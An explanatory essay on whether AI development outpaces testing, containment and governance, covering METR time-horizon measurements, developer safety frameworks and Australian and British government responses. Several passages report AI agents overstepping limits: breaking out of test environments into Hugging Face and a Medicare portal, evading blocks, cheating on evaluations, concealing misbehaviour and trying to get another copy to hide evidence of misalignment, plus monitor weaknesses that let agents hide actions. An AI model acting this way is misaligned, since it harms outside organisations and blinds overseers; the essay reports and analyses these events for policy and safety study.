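# Whether AI Development Can Outpace Safe Deployment, and Whether Rival States Can Recognise the Danger Together

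## What does it mean for AI to outpace safe deployment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) outpaces safe deployment when companies and armed forces build and use AI systems faster than anyone learns to test, contain and govern them. Development means training and improving a system, and deployment means putting it to real use, whether by the public, a state or the developer's own staff. Safe-deployment capacity consists of the tests, containment, trained people, rules and emergency procedures needed to use a system at an acceptable risk. If that capacity develops too slowly, people come to rely on systems before they know how those systems fail or how to stop them.

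The claim has military and commercial versions. Denise Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that states competing to adopt AI decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders, risk fielding them before testing them enough. She considers global governance efforts too slow and fragmented to keep up. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, applies the same reasoning to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. She argues that if each model helps build the next one sooner, there is less time each round to check that the new model is safe before it starts work on its successor.

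### Three speeds

Of the speeds being compared, researchers measure capability growth best. They usually track a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by the AI-testing non-profit METR, describes the organisation's method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can work unattended for two hours, or that it has even odds on every two-hour task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had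 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR's enlarged task suite for 2026 gave a much faster trend from 2024 on, close to tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The post also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. Other measures also show an acceleration since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, though Epoch cautions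 that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

AI use can lag behind capability or run ahead of it. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal AI work. He finds that the models handled real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google at 80% success, while extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. A company that needs dependable help with long projects may therefore have to wait well beyond the date benchmark charts suggest. An army, however, can field a mediocre system immediately. Garcia reports that many decision-support systems are already active in military missions, and she regards machine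 learning as inherently unreliable in situations outside its training data.

Safe-deployment capacity is the hardest of the three to measure because it has many parts. One part is evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Measuring one model's time horizon takes METR at least one to two weeks, since test software breaks, tasks need repair and people must check the runs for cheating. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. It looked mainly at how much the model might speed up AI research, and did not try to determine whether the model had particular alignment properties, which roughly means whether it pursues the aims its developer intended. Other parts, such as containment, staff training and legislation, each have a different timetable, and a good test is of little use to an organisation with no procedure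 for acting on the result.

The argument that AI can outpace safe deployment is about the lag between the day someone begins to use a new ability and the day adequate tests, safeguards and rules for it are in place. These dates are easier to compare than the growth rates of capability and safe-deployment capacity. The growth rates cannot be compared directly because only capability has a unit, hours of human work.

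That interval often starts before public release. A system under training or test may already have tools and a network connection that would let it damage computers outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Featured Research* lists an investigation of the incident, dated 26 August. Internal deployment comes next. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic's test scores covered three internal models stronger than any the public had seen, and a developer's staff can give such models access to code and research long before customers can use them. Public release then adds risks from scale and misuse. A model can therefore be dangerous before it goes on sale, and safeguards that begin on launch day miss any harm it does earlier.

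### Where the argument comes from

The oldest of its sources is David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, recounts his argument that a technology is easy to steer early on, when people know too little about its harms to justify steering it. By the time they know, control has become expensive and slow. Part of the reason is political, because a technology gains constituencies with an interest in keeping it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out. Collingridge still proposed remedies, including keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error and limiting how deeply a technology becomes entrenched.

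Collingridge's dilemma would arise even with a slow technology, whereas the "pacing problem" is about the relative speed of technology and oversight. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects evidence that science and technology have accelerated while legislatures, regulators and courts have slowed down. In one of Gary Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied air pollution clean-up duties to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Marchant recommends writing laws on the assumption that they will go out of date, with sunset clauses, compulsory reviews and broad principles instead of detailed rules.

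In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig accepts the reasons for seeking military superiority but denies that superiority amounts to security. Deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents. New military technology also spreads, often to states with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. An AI system or a pathogen that one country releases by mistake may harm every country, which makes it a shared hazard. Danzig concludes that the United States must help its opponents keep control of their technology.

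### An illustration in numbers

The doubling time determines how much the time horizon grows while people prepare tests and laws. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over *T* months. Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that the horizon is two hours today and doubles every four months. If a team takes a year to build a test suite for today's models, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(12/4), or 8, to 16 hours when the suite is ready. If a law takes three years, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(36/4), or 512, to 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work.

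The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, as the same sum for the other published estimates shows.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |
| 3.5 months | 11 times | about 1,250 times |

The example assumes a steady trend for three years, which isn't guaranteed. It also assumes short-sighted planners. The test designers consider only the models available when they start, and the legislators write a rule that fits only one level of ability. A law in Marchant's spirit, which would require risk to be kept acceptable and let a regulator revise the details, would not become 512 times less suitable in three years.

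The example is more realistic for test suites. METR opened its public page of time horizons on 6 February 2026, and on 8 May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November, it added much longer tasks. If horizons double every four months, they roughly triple in the half-year between the warning and the new tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who produced the November update, also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

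A model with 8 times the horizon is not necessarily 8 times as dangerous. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage when problems are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR likens these problems to work for a new hire with little background knowledge, and has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Danger also depends on what the task is, what the system has access to, how it tends to behave, and whether anyone can interrupt it. A very capable model on an isolated computer may do little harm, while a crude one that feeds target recommendations to a commander under time pressure may do a great deal because it is unreliable. A longer horizon does widen the range of things that could go wrong, because it brings harmful projects that need many connected steps within reach.

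### Three claims of different strength

People who say that AI is outpacing safety may mean any of three things. The weak claim is that safe-deployment capacity lags for a while. Proving it requires showing that a system was in use and posed a serious risk before the relevant test or safeguard existed. Anthropic's policy should provide a case where these dates can be checked. It names a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Rodriguez describes as two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 placed its models short of the threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that they appeared to have crossed it already. If she is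 right, any of those precautions still missing is an example of lag.

The strong claim is that the lag widens. A growing shortfall in hours is not enough to show this, because steady exponential growth produces one even when the delay is fixed. In the illustration above, the shortfall grows from 14 hours in the first year to 112 in the second, but a one-year delay always leaves the tests behind by a factor of eight. That ratio grows only if the delay lengthens or the doubling time shortens. The published estimates suggest that the doubling time has shortened. At the old pace, a one-year delay left the tests behind by a factor of 3.3, compared with 8 at a four-month doubling time.

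METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed a review of the company's internal data, points the same way. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Naam cites a different reading by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

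Faster development would not widen the lag if AI sped up safety work by as much. The most interesting support for the strong claim, though thin, is evidence that it might not. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Training by trial and reward works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Designing a good safety test and deciding whether its result is reassuring both take judgement. If models keep improving faster at work a computer can check, they will speed up building AI more than testing it. But the METR result covers one task from one organisation, and later models could reverse it.

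The catastrophic claim, that the lag permits irreversible harm, is the most serious, and it does not follow from the other two. The flaw in the ozone statute, for example, caused problems that a later amendment could fix. Supporting the catastrophic claim requires naming the harm, showing how a particular ability in a particular setting would lead to it, and explaining why nobody would intervene in time. Cotra's subtitle offers one possible premise, that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Naam's figures from real work are a reason to distrust extrapolations of that kind. Danzig thought that nobody could reliably estimate the risks of losing control of new military technologies. The length of the lag may not even matter much here, because an early-warning system with a short time horizon could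 raise a false nuclear alarm before anyone finds the fault, even if testing is only briefly delayed.

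## Can developers test and contain what they build?

The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to use. Those rules begin with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous without extra protection. OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, set thresholds for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

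The developer runs evaluations to find out which thresholds a model has reached, and often invites outsiders to run more. It then matches safeguards to the results. OpenAI uses alignment, monitoring and security measures, which limit "what AI systems can access or affect", in both research and products. In products, it also watches for malicious use and can block an answer or send a suspicious request to a less capable model. Outside experts attack these defences to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. In one exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI says it fixed product flaws and retrained parts of its monitoring software in response.

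Developers usually have options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's new top model for general customers, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, goes mainly to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification.

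A developer can defend a release by showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or by accepting that it has the ability and showing that the safeguards will hold. Showing that the ability is missing takes less work, but it depends entirely on the tests. If the tests miss an ability, the developer releases the model without the safeguards it needs. If they cannot rule an ability out, a careful developer has to assume the model has it. OpenAI faced that situation in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that preliminary evidence suggested its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

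### Tests without enough hard tasks

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmark scores gave little idea of what a model could do in the real world. The measure needs tasks that the best models fail. For most of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, only five of which take skilled humans 16 hours or longer. Once a model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, the position of the fitted curve depends on those five. Repeated runs add little information because a model often gets the same result on a given task each time. The suite therefore gives a fair lower bound on what such a model can do, but almost no information about the upper bound.

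METR (2026) had a different problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways, and each gave a different time horizon.

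| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

All three treatments are defensible. The attempts could count as failures because Sol did not do the task as set, or as successes because finding the exploit may take skill and a model that cheats might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Discarding them avoids that choice but leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. The choice of scoring rule makes the highest value about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

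METR considered none of the three numbers robust, so it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to assess Sol against OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach the Critical level. That judgement may well be right, but the trend is weak evidence about a model that might depart from it, and threshold tests are mainly meant to detect such models.

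METR's independence had limits as well. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

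The longer tasks that METR added in November ease the shortage at the top of the scale. METR has also begun testing judgement, which is harder to score. Newsroom America describes one of the new exercises, in which models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is sceptical of claims about imminent superintelligence, welcomed the change and said much more of this work was needed.

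### The break-in at Hugging Face

Testing a dangerous ability is itself dangerous, because testers usually loosen or remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. A model that refuses to attack computers will score badly on a test of attacking computers, even if it is capable of such attacks. For this reason, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. During such a test, containment has to prevent the harm that the safeguards would normally prevent.

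Containment failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several models "under reduced safeguards". The agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other companies' systems. Their main target was Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found that about 1,200 agents were on a secret message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

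Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July that blamed an autonomous AI agent of unknown origin. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but OpenAI's later investigation found that an unreleased research model of similar scale had carried out most of the attack.

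OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the trouble to May, more than two months before the break-in, when agents began using a shared internal service to communicate with one another. In early July they compromised the service and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier.

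In a June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, only weeks before the attack, METR noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect minor misconduct, it would probably detect worse. OpenAI's monitoring did pick up a good deal, but OpenAI had no rule requiring a process to stop after a warning. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI has since adopted one, under which a flagged process stops if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is a false alarm.

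According to CyberScoop's account of the report, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. The agents attacked an outside company, which was not part of the test they had been given. METR thought the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation scored its answers. If so, it resembles the cheating METR had seen from Sol in June, but on a far larger scale and with a real victim. Developers who treat cheating on tests as merely a scoring nuisance may be overlooking an early form of the same behaviour.

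Outsiders have only partly checked this account. METR and Redwood wrote a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May therefore rests on OpenAI's own report.

### Other failures of containment

Anthropic had this problem too. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, in some cases as early as April. OpenAI has meanwhile been reviewing its models' past activity, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number covers incidents of every severity, and most may have been trivial, but it does show that the July attack was not an isolated event.

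In September, AISI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unrequested attacks in 29.2% of test runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests took place in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so no real computer was at risk, and the figures do not predict how often the released product would carry out such attacks with its safeguards on. Astra's higher rate may mean that it is more inclined to start these attacks or that it is better at finishing them. The distinction hardly matters for containment, because either way Astra's containment has to withstand successful attacks in nearly five times as many runs as Sol's.

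OpenAI's containment failed on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments on purpose. In the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which they used to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors.

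One of the flaws was in a widely used data-compression tool. According to The Straits Times, the tool's developers had fixed the code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A developer's containment therefore depends partly on software that other people maintain on their own schedules. In October, METR and Redwood described further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every hole affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

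### The brakes that worked

The same record contains the best evidence that developers can stop. Right after the July break-in, OpenAI paused the use of its most capable models in research runs that could execute code. In August it announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security reports that it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. A September pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations and some of its riskier training for several weeks.

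These pauses cost money. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company in a close contest does not accept such delays for show. Two rivals paused in the same summer, which is hard to reconcile with critics' view that commercial pressure makes any pause impossible.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is even stronger evidence, because it came before public release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but shelved it after internal tests in which, according to press reports, it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The process worked roughly as designed, since a test found a dangerous tendency and managers acted on the result.

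The pauses were short, though, and all except the shelved release followed a failure or a specific warning that one was possible. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when its repairs were good enough to resume. By 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the shelving, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and TecAdmin counts new flagship models from all three big US laboratories within ten days that month. A few weeks is long enough to patch software and tighten network security, but much less than METR or AISI would need to design, check and repeat a new set of difficult tests.

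Outside scrutiny may last longer than the pauses. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that by early December OpenAI had announced it would admit at least some form of embedded evaluators, independent reviewers who work inside the company. Their value will depend on whether they can examine a period such as May 2026 without OpenAI's invitation.

### A threshold that is hard to read

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is also hard to measure. Testing a model cannot show whether the threshold has been crossed, because it concerns the speed of a whole company's research. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of that speed attributable to AI. If this is correct, it is good news for anyone worried about the lag.

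In November, METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores to estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the acceleration shows up in unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included those newer models.

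The two findings are closer than they look. A rate 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9 times the old rate. AI's estimated 80% share of that increase is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the rate to about 1.7 times the old one, which is a large effect but less than a doubling. The arithmetic is rough, because the 80% estimate is very uncertain and the interval around 1.9 is wide. It shows that a company and its reviewer can look at much the same evidence and disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed without either being careless.

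METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but differs on the threshold, finding it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning line. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also said the public risk report understated the acceleration then under way. A warning line is useful only if someone notices when models cross it. On METR's reading, confirmation may have come more than three months late, and it took 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff.

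Better evidence will be difficult to get. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight because people answered casually and a faster individual does not make a company faster by the same factor. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the heavy redactions, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Forecasts have also been a poor guide. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

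### Does slow adoption buy time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that capability sets the pace at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that adoption is slow because habits, training, law and company structure change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production around it. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm, the demand for proof of safety slows adoption further. On this view, society will have years of experience with weaker systems before it depends on stronger ones, and its institutions can adapt as they did to earlier technologies.

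US adoption figures fit the argument reasonably well. According to figures published in August 2026, the share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That growth is steady but much slower than the growth in the time-horizon charts. Firms count as users whether they occasionally query a chatbot or have agents run a department, so the share that relies heavily on AI must be smaller.

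Firms have good reason to hesitate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The gap Naam found between benchmark extrapolations and real work at OpenAI also widened from June to October.

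Slow adoption protects people from harms that arise through wide use, such as a hospital's dependence on unreliable software, but it offers little protection from a system that can reach outside computers during a test, as the July break-in showed. Hugging Face did not have to adopt anything to become a victim. The model that did most of the damage had no customers, and a higher or lower rate of AI use among American firms would not have changed the outcome.

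Developers also adopt their own products unusually quickly. Anthropic's researchers, using unreleased models, reported far larger gains than ordinary firms do. An economy can change slowly on average while the few companies with the most capable systems change very fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controlling AI with familiar engineering methods, such as limiting a system's access to what it needs and installing fail-safes, and they put less trust in getting its values right. By that standard, the break-in was a lapse in ordinary security, and OpenAI's repairs were ordinary too: patches, tighter networks and faster shutdowns. The incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis more as advice on what to do than as a prediction that there will be time to do it. OpenAI made the main repairs after its agents had entered another company's systems, and needed more after September.

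### When checking costs more than doing

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) use a formal model of two costs to explain why people might use AI that they have not checked. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying whether the AI did the right thing falls slowly, if at all, because verification takes human time and experience. The difference between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to verify is the "measurability gap", which separates work into four zones.

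| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

Early commercial AI stayed mostly in the safe zone because a person can judge a picture or a few lines of code in seconds. But an agent may finish overnight a project that would take an expert several weeks, and a proper review still takes days. As automation gets cheaper, more work of this kind moves into the runaway zone.

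An example much simpler than the paper's own model shows why a sensible firm might go ahead anyway. Suppose that checking an agent's work costs *c*, that leaving it unchecked causes an expected harm of *H*, and that the firm would bear only a fraction *k* of that harm. The firm saves money by skipping the check whenever *kH* < *c*, even if *c* < *H* and the check would leave society as a whole better off. If the expected harm is $10,000, the check costs $4,000 and the firm would pay for a tenth of the damage, the firm would be spending $4,000 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000, so it skips the check. Catalini and colleagues call the harm that falls on others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the unchecked work looks productive until its hidden faults emerge.

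Raising *k* is the obvious remedy, and they recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare disasters. The July break-in shows that liability is still unsettled. OpenAI bore some of the losses through delays and repairs, but The Record noted open questions about liability and disclosure. It was also unclear whether Hugging Face, whose chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

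The number of people who can verify may also shrink. Experts develop their judgement partly by doing routine work early in their careers, so if AI takes over that work, fewer people become experts. Senior staff also turn their knowledge into training data for systems that may replace them. The paper derives both effects from theory, and they would take years to appear. Its main result, that the gap keeps widening, also follows from the assumption that human time limits verification.

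OpenAI is betting against that assumption. It expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that safeguards grow along with capability. The events of the autumn partly support that expectation. When OpenAI's agents attacked their own enclosure, they found holes that the company's engineers had missed, and success was easy to confirm because an agent either got out or did not. It is harder to confirm that an evaluation is well designed, so AI may make containment easier to check long before it can help decide whether a model is safe to release.

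Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, since the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. A system could also be able to persuade its monitor. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR before the break-in included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

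## Can governments keep up with developers?

A developer that voluntarily pauses training also decides when to resume. Only governments can set limits that a company cannot lift by itself, and they need four things. A government must be able to learn what an AI system can do and what it has already done. It needs legal power to demand information, attach conditions or stop the work. It needs staff who can use that power, since a right to inspect a model is of little use to an office where nobody knows how to test one. It also needs a way to respond in an emergency, when there may be only hours to act.

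### Ninety-two days in Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased agent by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent tried to use a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked some of its requests and the agent found a way around the blocks. The agent saw non-public material, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

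On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The timeline below follows Information Age's account of them, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, and uses Australian Eastern time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
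| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

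The agent got in on 18 June US time, 19 June in Australia. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the US date. Counting from the Australian date, the news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach for the first 54 of those days and spent the next 29 establishing the facts. The Australian government had the news for the last nine.

The government's clearest failure was in finding out what had happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. High-level contact did not help, since the government formally heard of the breach about a week after Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according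 to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The government also lacked the legal power to make developers report such a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report one, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It is less clear whether the breach itself was a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, Marles says the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken that law. HeadTopics later reported that the agent had broken no current law. The police gave a narrower reason for not investigating, saying that nobody had formally reported a crime.

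Staffing was a smaller problem. Services Australia's security team and its penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system, confirmed the flaw a day after they began checking it. The country's AI specialists, at the AI Safety Institute, became involved much later. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes the institute as an advisory body with A$30 million in funding and no statutory powers. Nobody had involved it by 19 September, when an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether Services Australia had done so and suggested acting soon "as we will get asked when they were advised".

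The emergency response was slow, but it worked. The agency took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the flaw. It reasonably rated the impact "low", so the nine days do not show how quickly Australia would react to a disaster. The first day and a half is more worrying, because nobody had read the email, so its seriousness could not have affected the delay. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke says that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years in the past. OpenAI's warning went unread for more than three times those 10 hours. The delay was not entirely a surprise, since Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* had reported an audit that found Services Australia's arrangements for managing such incidents only "partly effective".

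On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. His government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and to create a regulator that can evaluate models and fine companies. It will also consider a new offence for developers whose models do harm that they had not taken reasonable measures to prevent, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. A year earlier, Australia had dropped its plans for mandatory guardrails.

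A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 48 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have heard by about 14 August, 27 days sooner. The 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach would have been the same. Shortening that period would require better monitoring while a model is still in development, and the planned regulator would oversee security controls at that stage too. The review also recommended some protection from penalties for companies that report in time. That is sensible when the developer may be the only one who knows about a breach, since heavy fines for every reported breach would encourage companies not to report.

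### Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation founded inside a ministry in 2023, is the best-known state body for testing AI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. AISI's testers have found weaknesses in OpenAI's defences and examined GPT-6 Astra before release with the cyber safeguards switched off. Few governments could do that work, let alone get a developer to hand over such a model.

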